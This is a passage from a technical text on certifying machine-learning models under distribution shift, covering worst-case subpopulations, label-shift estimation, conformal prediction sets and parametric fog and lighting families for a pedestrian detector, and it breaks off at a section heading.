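Jeong and Namkoong studied whether enrolment in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, increases visits to the doctor. In 2009 survey data with 82,993 observations, the average effect was positive and significant at the 99% level. Over the worst 80% of the population it was no longer significant, even though α = 80% allows density ratios of at most 1.25. The effect did lose significance in later years as the population changed. They also analysed an experiment with 20,783 survey responses that compared attitudes to spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The effect of the wording remained significant in every subpopulation making up at least 20% of the population.

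Li and colleagues used the worst case to choose between classifiers of satellite images with 62 categories of land use. They evaluated four models on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then checked the choice on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Region, year, cloud cover and similar data defined the subpopulations. Lower loss is better:

| Model | Loss, images up to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
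|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

On the older images, the DenseNet with invariant training did better on average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did better on the worst-case estimate, and its advantage grew as α decreased. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was slightly better overall and much better in Africa. Choosing by the worst-case estimate would therefore have given the right model, but the estimate could not guarantee how well any of the models would do in 2018, since new images need not form a subpopulation of old ones.

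### Choosing α

If the engineer can forecast the deployment conditions, α should be 1 divided by the largest plausible density ratio. A manufacturer who expects night and fog to become at most four times as common would set α to 25%. To protect particular people, Li and colleagues suggest using the share of the smallest group of concern. They wanted a dosing model for the blood thinner warfarin to work for patients aged 50 or older of every race, and the smallest such group made up 5% of the 4,788 patients in their data. At α = 5%, the loss of the models they compared was up to six times the average.

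When neither approach gives a clear answer, one can fix the acceptable loss and find the smallest α that meets it. Li and colleagues call this value, α*, a certificate of robustness. If a miss rate of 10% is acceptable, the detector's α* is 6.7% when only the weather may shift, and 20% in the joint version. A customer can then compare this figure with the driving the car will do. Either certificate is only as accurate as the estimate of the loss curve, which is least reliable at small α.

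Choosing α = 25% does not guarantee a 5.0% miss rate for smaller groups, such as the 5% of encounters in fog, where the rate is 12%. Smaller groups get a weaker guarantee. If the bound at level α is C, a group with share s below α has a failure rate of at most Cα/s, because a higher rate would push the average of any group of share α containing it above C. For fog, this gives a valid bound of 25%, which is too loose to be of much use.

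An overall guarantee has the same weakness in practice. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies a system that silences hospital alarms it classifies as false, with a 5% limit on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. The system met the limit overall, but in recordings without a usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) in recordings with all signals. If these two groups were the whole population, a joint bound would need α = 3.4% to protect the smaller one, and the resulting bound would be 92%. Measuring the smaller group directly gives a far more useful figure, but this requires data on whether the pulse signal was usable.

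The share α is also a share of the test data, not of real-world driving. If fog makes up 20% of the encounters on some route but only 1% of the test data, a certificate with α = 5% may not cover a vehicle that drives that route in fog every morning. No choice of α covers weather that is absent from the test population.

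## Label shift

Label shift changes only the class frequencies, from p(y) to q(y), and keeps the distribution of X given Y fixed. The density ratio therefore depends only on the label: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). Because the shift is restricted in this way, label shift can do without the cap that a subpopulation bound needs on how common any kind of encounter may become. Every class that occurs in deployment must also occur in the nominal data.

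A presence detector, which decides whether each camera frame contains a pedestrian, illustrates label shift better than the running example. Every encounter in that example contains a pedestrian, so there are no class frequencies to change. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of the frames that contain one and raises a false alarm in 1% of the empty frames. If pedestrians appear in 10% of nominal frames, its error rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%.

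### When the class causes the appearance

Label shift is plausible when the class causes the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives diagnosis and object recognition as motivating cases, because diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Similarly, a car that moves from motorways to a city centre meets more pedestrians, but a pedestrian at a given distance and in a given light looks the same.

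Class frequencies differ between places. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, count the larger labelled objects in nuImages, a set of street photographs from Singapore and Boston. Cars make up 40% of these objects in Singapore and 56% in Boston, adult pedestrians 8.9% and 6.0%, and trailers 0.15% and 3.8%. The density ratio for trailers, Boston to Singapore, is 26.

The assumption that appearance stays fixed within each class is harder to establish. For the presence detector, it is most likely to fail in the class of empty frames, which can contain anything except a pedestrian. If a new city has more statues and advertising posters, the false-alarm rate rises even though pedestrians look the same. Splitting a broad class into narrower ones makes the assumption more credible, but each new class adds an unknown frequency and needs its own test data.

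### The same data under covariate shift

Lipton and colleagues use a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs to contrast the two models. To add hypothetical numbers, suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, and 80% of them cough, compared with 10% of other patients. Then 10.7% of all patients cough, and 7.5% of the coughing patients have pneumonia. One winter, the share of patients who cough rises to 13.5%.

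- Under covariate shift, 7.5% of coughing patients still have pneumonia, so its prevalence has risen only to 1.2%.
- Under label shift, pneumonia still makes 80% of its sufferers cough, so prevalence must have reached 5% to produce that many coughs. About 30% of coughing patients now have pneumonia.

The estimates differ by a factor of four, and the unlabelled data are not enough to determine which is right. The second is right in an epidemic. If dust in the air is making healthy people cough, neither model is correct.

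Covariate shift and label shift can both hold only in special cases. Covariate shift multiplies the probability of each pair (x, y) by a factor v(x), and label shift multiplies it by w(y). If both hold, then v(x) = w(y) for every pair that can occur, so two labels that can occur with the same input must have the same factor. If such inputs link all the classes, every class has the same factor, which must be 1 because probabilities sum to 1, so the distribution has not shifted. A shift can satisfy both models when the input determines the class, as a sharp daylight image usually does.

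The choice of model therefore matters when images are ambiguous. The grey shape in fog was a pedestrian one time in ten on motorways but four times in ten in northern towns, which contradicts covariate shift. Label shift fully explains the change if pedestrians are six times as common, relative to posts, in the towns as on the motorways.

### A worst case with K − 1 unknowns

With K classes, let e_k be the error rate on class k. Label shift keeps it fixed, so the target error rate is

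q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + q_K e_K.

Only the class frequencies q_k are unknown, and because they sum to 1, only K − 1 of them are free. Maximising the overall error rate over these frequencies is a linear program. The solution puts all the probability on the class with the highest error rate, so no label shift can raise the overall error rate above that class's. For the presence detector, the error rate is 1% + 4% × q, where q is the fraction of frames that contain a pedestrian, so it reaches 5% only if every frame contains one.

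Engineers can add what they know as further linear constraints. If pedestrians never appear in more than 30% of frames, the worst case is 2.2%. Capping the density ratio of each class gives the CVaR of the previous section, with only the class distribution allowed to shift.

If the prevalence of pedestrians doubles to 20%, the true error rate becomes 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. Each ball below is just large enough to contain this shift.

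| Ball | Radius | Worst case, full ball | Worst case, only prevalence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.056 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| KL | 0.044 | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| No limit | none | 100% | 5.0% |

The first three rows of the last column show no conservatism because, with two classes, one number describes the shift and the radius determines its size. With more classes, some conservatism returns, as it did with mixes of weather.

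A bound that holds for arbitrary class frequencies can be no lower than the error on the worst class. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, report that a standard network has an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, but as much as 80% on some classes. The bound would then be at least 80%, which is nearly useless. Rare classes loosen it further because, like small subgroups, they have too little test data for a tight limit on their error.

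The argument also covers only an average over all frames. The share of alarms that are false is a ratio of two such averages and has no comparable limit. For the presence detector, this share is 8.7% under P but rises to 51% if pedestrians appear in only 1% of frames. A driver may well stop trusting the car if about half of its braking is for no reason, even though the error rate has fallen to about 1%.

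### Estimating the frequencies from unlabelled predictions

The 5% bound needs no data from deployment. With unlabelled target frames an engineer can estimate the actual prevalence, using a method that Lipton and colleagues call black box shift estimation. (They later found that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966.)

The detector's output ŷ depends on the true label only through the image. Since label shift fixes the distribution of images given the label, it also fixes the distribution of outputs given the label. The share of target frames that receive output i is therefore

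q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j q(ŷ = i | y = j) q(j) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j).

Write C for the K × K confusion matrix with entries p(ŷ = i, y = j), and μ for the vector of output shares in the target. Then μ = Cw, and so

w = C⁻¹μ.

The engineer estimates C from labelled nominal data and estimates μ by counting the classifier's outputs in deployment. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated, as long as C has an inverse.

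For the presence detector the system reduces to one equation. The alarm rate is 0.95q + 0.01(1 − q), which is 10.4% under P. If the car reports alarms in 19.8% of its frames, then

q = (0.198 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.20,

and the error rate has moved from 1.4% to 1.8%. An analyst who assumed covariate shift, with the alarm as the input, would get 2.2% from the same alarm rate. Under label shift, precision in q matters little here, because an error of 5 points in the prevalence changes the error rate by only 0.2 points.

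#### When the matrix is nearly singular

The denominator above is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the two rates sum to 1, the alarm rate is the same at every prevalence, C has no inverse and the predictions contain no information about q. If the sum is close to 1, the estimate is very noisy. With 10,000 unlabelled frames and a prevalence of 20%, the good detector's estimate of q has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points from sampling noise in the alarm rate. A detector that misses 60% of pedestrians and raises false alarms in 30% of empty frames has a denominator of 0.1, and the standard error of its estimate is 4.7 points.

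For K classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability the squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m),

where n is the number of labelled nominal examples, m is the number of unlabelled target examples and σ is the smallest singular value of C. Even a perfect classifier has a σ equal to the frequency of its rarest class, and no classifier can exceed that. For the presence detector 1/σ² is about 110. For the 15 nuImages classes it is more than 400,000, because trailers are so rare in Singapore. The theorem also requires n to exceed 80 log(n)/σ², which for the presence detector means about 100,000 labelled frames. It explains what makes the problem hard, but it is a poor basis for a certificate.

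A shift in the predictions is also evidence that the data distribution has changed. Under the label-shift assumption and with an invertible confusion matrix C, the output shares stay the same if and only if the class frequencies do, so Lipton and colleagues test for shift by comparing outputs instead of images. The test cannot distinguish label shift from other kinds, because with K − 1 free output shares and K − 1 unknown frequencies, some label shift can explain almost any set of outputs. The exceptions are outputs that would require impossible class frequencies. An alarm rate of 0.5%, for instance, would imply a negative prevalence, so the false-alarm rate must have changed.

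Later work mainly refines the estimate. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, states the underlying condition without reference to a classifier. The input distributions of the classes must be linearly independent, so none can be a mixture of the others. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adjusts the estimated class frequencies one target example at a time, starting with the classifier's most confident predictions. This method requires the classifier's probabilities, whereas the confusion matrix requires only its predicted labels.

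### Prediction sets weighted by label

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts the weighted quantiles of Tibshirani and colleagues. The new example's weight depends on its input under covariate shift, but on its unknown label under label shift, so the method tries each candidate label y. It gives the new example the weight w(y), finds a separate weighted threshold for y as before, and includes y in the prediction set if its score does not exceed that threshold.

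A conformal set built with the true weights contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. For estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only in the limit as the data used to estimate them grows without bound, and under a mild continuity condition. They tested the method on three simulated classes whose frequencies moved from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal sets fell short of their target coverage, while sets with estimated weights did about as well as sets with the true ones. On wine-quality data with a larger shift, the estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage than the true weights.

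They also discuss a method that needs no weights and instead calibrates a separate threshold on the examples of each class. If every class has 90% coverage, so does any mixture of classes. This is the argument for the worst-class bound, applied to prediction sets. The sets are larger when classes overlap, and each class needs at least nine calibration examples for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, or 99 at 99%. The thresholds carry over to deployment only because label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if inputs and labels may shift together without restriction, no method can find the right thresholds for all classes without labelled target data.

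Labels such as the distance to a pedestrian are continuous, so they have no finite confusion matrix unless they are binned. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) extends the weighting to such labels and recovers the coverage that ordinary conformal intervals lose. The residual scores common in this setting give every interval the same width. In *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) vary the width with the model's uncertainty, adjusted for the shift. All the methods they compared lost some coverage under stronger shifts because the density ratios were estimates.

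### Allowing for errors in the weights

A certificate has to account for the uncertainty in w. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) computes a confidence interval for each of the K² entries of C and each of the K output shares. It then solves μ = Cw by Gaussian elimination on these intervals, which gives an interval for each weight, and applies the rejection sampling of Park and colleagues with the least favourable weights in those intervals. The weight intervals follow from binomial counts and, unlike those for covariate shift, need no smoothness assumption, provided that label shift holds and the classifier is accurate enough for the elimination to work.

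The method was tested on five datasets, with 100 repetitions each, allowing a 0.05% probability that a calibration set breaks the limit. The table lists the larger shift for each dataset.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Share of the class that grew most | Failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart (survey data) | 42,000 | 6% to 36.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 27,000 | 10% to 40% | 10% |
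| AG News (articles) | 26,000 | 7.7% to 62.5% | 5% |
| Entity-13 (photographs) | 52,000 | 7.7% to 43.7% | 10% |
| ChestX-ray | 67,200 | 4.5% to 44.5% | 30% |

The method kept its guarantee in every experiment, unlike PAC sets built without correcting for the shift or by using the estimated weights as if they were exact. Dividing the failure limit by the largest weight also preserved the guarantee, but it usually gave larger sets. The exception was a small shift on CIFAR-10, from 10% to 18.2%, where the two methods gave sets of similar size. When the shift is that small, accounting for uncertainty about the weights enlarges the sets about as much as dividing by the largest weight does.

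Li and colleagues show that much of this uncertainty comes from the elimination. It can use the same matrix entry at its upper limit in one step and at its lower limit in another, so no single matrix produces the resulting interval. They instead keep every non-negative weight vector w for which, in each row of the system, the range of Cw overlaps the interval for μ. These conditions are linear, so linear programs can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. These intervals are never wider than those from elimination. In simulations, the elimination intervals were about 1.2 times as wide as the linear-program intervals with two classes, and about 1,900 times as wide with 200 or more. The linear programs for 500 classes took 1.7 seconds.

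Wide intervals can also hide a false assumption. In a simulation with five classes and a nominal coverage of 90%, Li and colleagues compared data that obeyed label shift with data in which every class had 20% more variance in the target distribution.

| Sample size for the weights | Label shift holds: point estimate | Label shift holds: intervals | Label shift fails: point estimate | Label shift fails: intervals |
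|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

When the label shift assumption fails, the intervals still reach 90% coverage with little data, because the allowance for sampling error is large enough to cover the change in appearance too. With more data, that allowance shrinks and coverage falls below 90%. The street photographs seem to behave the same way. With Singapore as the source and Boston as the target, coverage was below 90% even with the true class weights, so the objects within each class probably differ between the cities. Sets built from intervals kept coverage above 90%, but no theorem guarantees this.

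### Training against the worst class frequencies

All these methods leave the classifier unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead train a classifier for the worst class frequencies within a KL ball around the training frequencies. Their example is a vehicle camera that records a different mix of objects in each part of a city, where retraining for every mix is impractical. A radius of zero gives ordinary training, and an infinite radius gives training for the worst class alone.

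Training alternates between updating the network and updating the adversary. The network takes a gradient step with each example weighted by the ratio of the adversary's class frequency to the training frequency. The adversary then multiplies each class's frequency by a factor that grows exponentially with that class's loss. If the resulting frequencies fall outside the ball, they are moved back towards the training frequencies. Since these updates can be unstable, Zhang and colleagues clip large losses and keep every frequency above zero.

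The ImageNet experiments measured the highest error an adversary could cause by changing the class frequencies within a given KL distance. When the allowed distance was large, robust training lowered this error by about 8 points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on the validation images. Training with a KL radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger radii made training unstable. Training for the worst class alone either behaved like ordinary training or failed, depending on the adversary's learning rate. Training with the adversary's final class frequencies fixed from the start also did worse, particularly on easy classes.

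Zhang and colleagues found that the radius used in training did not match the trained model's robustness, even on the training images, so the radius does not guarantee that robustness. An engineer who wants a bound still has to measure the finished model's error rate on each class with fresh data and solve the worst-case problem for that model.

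## Parametric families for weather, lighting and other conditions

An engineer can measure the error rate on every class because there are only a few classes, but weather conditions such as fog density vary continuously. The test data may also contain none of the densest fog that the car will encounter, and no reweighting can represent fog that is missing from the data.

A parametric family assigns a distribution Q_θ of images and labels to each value of an environment parameter θ, such as fog density. The ambiguity set contains Q_θ for every θ in a stated range. The miss rate is then a function r(θ), which the engineer can measure at chosen values of θ.

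### Four kinds of family

Families differ in how θ changes the distribution, and so in what they hold fixed.

| Kind of family | What θ is | What stays fixed | Can it include conditions absent from the test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture weights | The share of each named condition | Images and labels within each condition | No |
| Image transformation | The strength of an effect, such as fog density | The scene, its labels and the formula for the effect | Yes |
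| Exponential tilt | A change in the log-odds or mean of one variable, given others | Every other conditional distribution, including images given the variables | No |
| Conditioned generative model | An input to a trained network, such as illumination | The network and its random input | Yes, if the network can render them |

The mixes of clear weather, night and fog in earlier sections form a family parametrized by mixture weights. A safety analysis that uses one perception model for day and another for night also fits this form. Such a family needs real data from every condition but no simulation. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the conditions can differ. They kept the object detector YOLOv8x fixed and chose its confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. On DAWN, a set of real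 traffic photographs in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all conditions. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28–36% at night on the driving dataset BDD100K.

Separate thresholds restored the limit in each of these conditions, and therefore in any mix of them. But they produced up to 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN and between 43 and 117 at night on BDD100K. The car also has to recognise the current condition to pick the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

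Fog has a standard image transformation, Koschmieder's law, which *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) applies to clear photographs. If J is the clear value of a pixel, A the brightness of the fog and d the distance to the object, the foggy value is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

The coefficient β sets the fog's density, and visibility is about 3/β, the distance at which 5% of the light from the scene arrives. At a visibility of 150 m, 37% of the light from a pedestrian 50 m away arrives, and 14% from one 100 m away. The method needs the distance to every pixel, which a second network estimates from the photograph. The transformation does not move pedestrians or add other changes that come with fog, such as wet roads and drivers switching on their headlights.

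An exponential tilt changes how often a recorded variable takes each value. For example, it could multiply the odds that a pedestrian wears dark clothes at night without changing how pedestrians in dark clothes look. A conditioned generative model can also render effects that have no simple formula, such as headlights reflected in a wet road, but nobody can list exactly what the model holds fixed, and any mistake in what it learned about night becomes part of the ambiguity set.

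### The worst condition and the worst mix

A real deployment contains many values of θ. If μ is their distribution, the overall miss rate is the average

∫ r(θ) dμ(θ).

As with class frequencies, the worst distribution μ puts all its weight on the single worst value of θ. The engineer therefore needs to know the range of θ but not how often each value occurs.

Limits on how often each θ occurs tighten this bound. Suppose weather records show that at most a share s of encounters falls in some severe part of the range, and let M and m be the highest miss rates in the severe part and in the rest, with M ≥ m. The worst case is then

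s·M + (1 − s)·m.

Other linear constraints on μ, and caps on the density ratio of θ, work as they did for class frequencies.

### A certificate for a range of fog densities

Suppose the manufacturer measures the detector's miss rate at five fog densities, where 0 is clear air and 1 is as thick as the average fog in the test data. The rates are 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 12%. These measurements constrain the miss rate at density 0.9 only if there is a limit on how fast the rate can change with density. Assume that the rate changes by at most L = 25 percentage points per unit of density.

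Between two neighbouring grid points, the rate can then climb from the left at slope L and must come down at slope L to reach the value on the right. If the measured rates are r₁ and r₂ and the points are h apart, the highest possible rate between them is

(r₁ + r₂ + L·h) / 2.

Between densities 0.75 and 1, this gives (7 + 12 + 6.25)/2 = 12.6%, reached at density 0.975. No other interval gives more, so the certified maximum over the whole range is 12.6%. If the car stops driving itself above density 0.5, the maximum is (2 + 4 + 6.25)/2 = 6.1%. If it drives at every density but at most 20% of encounters lie above 0.5, the average is at most 0.2 × 12.6% + 0.8 × 6.1% = 7.4%.

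The measured rates also have sampling error. Suppose each rate comes from 1,000 encounters. If each of the five upper limits holds with 99% confidence, all five hold together with at least 95% confidence.

| Fog density | Measured miss rate | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 12% | 14.6% |

If the engineer uses the upper limits instead of the measured rates, the certified maximum becomes 15.0% over the whole range and 7.6% up to density 0.5. This calculation is valid even if the five tests are not independent, so the engineer can use the same 1,000 clear scenes in every test and add simulated fog at a different density each time.

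The limit L is the weakest assumption. The steepest rise in the data is 20 points per unit, between densities 0.75 and 1. Measurements can refute a proposed limit but not confirm it, because the detector might fail abruptly between two grid points. With L = 50, the bound before sampling error is 15.8% instead of 12.6%. A finer grid reduces the dependence on L but needs more tests. The engineer might instead assume that thicker fog never makes pedestrians easier to detect. The worst density is then the highest one, and the bounds with sampling error are 14.6% and 5.7%.

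A grid soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. Five levels each of fog, rain and illumination make 125 combinations, and 31 parameters with five levels each would make more than 10²¹.

### Searching many parameters at once

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search such large families using only nominal data. They write the joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions and choose which of these may shift. Each shifting variable W, given its causes Z, must follow a conditional exponential family:

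P(W | Z) = g(W) · exp(η(Z)·T(W) − h(η(Z))).

Here T(W) is a summary of W called the sufficient statistic, g is a base measure, and h makes the probabilities sum to 1. η can be any function of Z. If W is binary, η is the log-odds and every conditional distribution of W given Z has this form. A shift replaces η(Z) by η(Z) + s(Z; θ), where the engineer picks s and s(Z; 0) = 0. The parametric robustness set contains the distributions for every vector θ within some limit, usually a maximum length λ.

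Every distribution in the set has the same possible outcomes as P, and its density ratio to P has an explicit formula. The engineer can therefore estimate the loss at any θ by reweighting samples from P. Finding the worst θ is harder, because the reweighted loss can have many local maxima, and large weights make the estimate noisy.

#### The shift gradient and Hessian

Thams and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty with a quadratic approximation around θ = 0:

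expected loss at θ ≈ E[ℓ] + θᵀG + ½ θᵀHθ.

G is the shift gradient and H the shift Hessian, the first and second derivatives of the expected loss. Both are covariances under P, so nobody has to estimate a density ratio. To see why, take a single variable with s = θ and no causes. The shifted probability of w is proportional to P(w)·exp(θT(w)). At θ = 0 the derivative of its logarithm is T(w) − E[T], so the derivative of the expected loss is E[ℓ·(T − E[T])], which is the covariance of ℓ and T. With causes Z, the same argument applies within each value of Z:

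G = E[cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, εεᵀ | Z)], where ε = T(W) − E[T(W) | Z].

In the running example, let W be 1 in fog and 0 otherwise. The miss rate is 12% in fog and 1.47% across all other conditions. Fog has a 5% share, so G is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10.53 = 0.50 percentage points, and H is G × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.45 points.

| θ, added to the log-odds of fog | Share of fog | True miss rate | Quadratic approximation |
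|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 13% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 28% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 51% | 6.9% | 5.5% |

The approximation is good for small shifts and too low for large ones. For a simple shift in one variable, Thams and colleagues bound its error by ½‖θ‖² times the largest change in the covariance behind H along the path from 0 to θ. That covariance depends on the shifted distributions, so the bound shows when the method works but cannot be computed from nominal data alone.

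The approximation makes the search tractable because maximising a quadratic function over all θ of length at most λ is the trust-region problem from optimisation. Specialised algorithms find the exact maximum in polynomial time, even when the function is not concave. The engineer can also replace the limit on length with any other single quadratic constraint, for example to allow larger shifts in fog than in rain.

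The quadratic estimate also reduces noise when a continuous variable shifts. In a simple case with a normally distributed variable, the variance of the reweighted estimate grows exponentially in θ², while the variance of the quadratic estimate grows like θ⁴. When the loss equals the variable itself and the shift is two standard deviations, the formulas give reweighting 11 times the variance of the quadratic estimate. For binary variables, reweighting stays accurate, but the quadratic estimate drifts from the true value.

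#### The CelebA experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They generated the faces from attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, using a network trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, so that they would know the true effect of every shift. The family had 31 parameters, one for the log-odds of each attribute given each combination of its causes. They limited the length of θ to 2 and ran the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each.

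The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. Its accuracy averaged 87.4% under shifts found with the quadratic approximation and 88.9% under shifts found by searching the reweighted loss directly (importance sampling). The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. In one typical shift, baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered accuracy as much.

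They then repeated the experiment with larger limits. The table gives average accuracies.

| Limit on θ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
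| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The reweighted search gave very inaccurate estimates for the shifts it found, probably because it tends to select values of θ at which a few heavily weighted errors inflate the loss in that particular sample. The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the quadratic approximation and then evaluate it by reweighting. The resulting estimates were within about 2.5 points of the true value at every limit.

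Even so, this search is a stress test. It shows that accuracy can fall at least this far, but it doesn't certify a worst case, because a worse θ may exist. At limits of 8 and 10, the reweighted search did find more harmful shifts. Using synthetic faces also guarantees that the distribution of images given the attributes never changes, which is the assumption a real deployment is most likely to break.

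#### The case against conditional subpopulations

Subbaswamy and colleagues also let one conditional distribution change, but they limit the change by considering worst-case conditional subpopulations with a minimum share α. Thams and colleagues argue that this method can select shifts that would never happen. In their example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A model that diagnoses patients partly from whether they were tested is 75% accurate.

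For any α below 27%, the worst conditional subpopulation is one in which every healthy patient gets the test and no sick patient does, and accuracy there is 16%. No hospital would test this way, but α gives no way to exclude this case, even though a share of a quarter sounds moderate.

In a parametric family, let θ₀ change the log-odds of being tested for everyone and θ₁ add a further change for the sick. With no limits, the worst case is again 16%. Restricting θ₁ to between −1 and 1 raises it to 50%, but the worst case is then a hospital that tests nobody. If testing changes only through θ₀, and the overall testing rate falls by at most 20 percentage points, the worst case is 69%. Thams and colleagues suggest repeating this process with medical experts, who judge whether each worst-case shift is realistic.

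The experts should judge the shift without considering the resulting accuracy, because a team could otherwise tighten the limits until the result looked acceptable. Thams and colleagues warn of false confidence if the family leaves out an important real change. They regard parametric families as complementary to conditional subpopulations, which allow changes that nobody thought to parameterise, including some absurd ones.

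### Models of natural variation

Tilting the distribution of recorded attributes cannot alter the images themselves. Robey and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use a model of natural variation, a function G(x, θ) that takes an image x and returns the same scene under condition θ. For rotation or scaling, the formula for G is known. For effects such as snow, they train a generative network on unlabelled images. They then choose the classifier's weights to minimise

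E_P[max over θ of ℓ(G(X, θ), Y)].

The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst θ, which is a stricter standard than the worst single θ. Suppose the detector misses 12% of pedestrians at fog density 1, and at density 0.75 it misses another 2% that it detects at density 1, perhaps because thicker fog hides a confusing background. The miss rate at the worst single density is still 12%, but the per-image worst case is at least 14%. The stricter figure remains valid if fog density depends on the scene, for example because fog gathers by rivers, where backgrounds differ.

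Training in this way improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the best existing classifiers on parts of ImageNet-c, a set of photographs with artificial snow, frost and similar effects. Robey and colleagues also combined models to handle two changes at once and reused a model on datasets it had not been trained on. The approach depends on an accurate G, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also states, and gains on artificial snow do not show that G matches real snow.

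#### Changing light

A mathematical result suggests that lighting variation needs few parameters. Zhu and colleagues note that images of a fixed convex object with a matte surface, under varying distant light, lie close to a nine-dimensional subspace. Nine numbers therefore describe nearly all the variation in an image with thousands of pixels, and the engineer can search over them.

A street at night meets few of these conditions. Headlights are close, wet asphalt is shiny, and a pedestrian's arm can cast a shadow on their body. The subspace is also specific to one object in one pose, so it changes as the pedestrian walks. Even where the approximation is good, the subspace may omit the small part of the variation that causes misses, as the principal components did in Zhu and colleagues' precipitation experiment.

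#### Generative ambiguity sets

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* takes θ to be all the weights of a generative model rather than a physical parameter. The model can be, for example, a diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise step by step. The ambiguity set contains the model's output distribution for every θ that keeps the reconstruction loss on the nominal data at or below ε.

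The reconstruction loss, plus terms that do not depend on θ, is an upper bound on the KL divergence of P from Q_θ. An ordinary KL ball instead limits the divergence of Q from P, and so excludes all unseen outcomes. The divergence of P from Q stays finite as long as Q covers everything that P does. If Q is 99% nominal data and 1% snow, this divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

By the same calculation, a reversed KL limit of 0.83 nats would by itself allow 56% of the probability to go anywhere, including to encounters in which the detector always fails. The divergence therefore does little to keep the set plausible. The set is restrained instead by the range of distributions that the network can produce, which nobody can check in the way one can check a statement about fog. If the network can come within a Wasserstein distance Γ of every possible target distribution, the search for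 the worst case has an additional error of at most Γ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. But measuring Γ would require knowing the possible targets, and a yes-or-no loss has no Lipschitz constant.

Training with the generative set gave more accurate forecasts of electricity data, on average, than the alternatives tested. The models trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024, and the tests used 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The mean squared error averaged 0.0163 with the generative set, 0.0288 with a KL ball and 0.0450 with ordinary training. The best alternative, a Wasserstein ball in the internal representation of a generative model, averaged 0.0230. These results do not show whether the worst case in the generative set bounds the real error.

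### Does simulated weather predict real errors?

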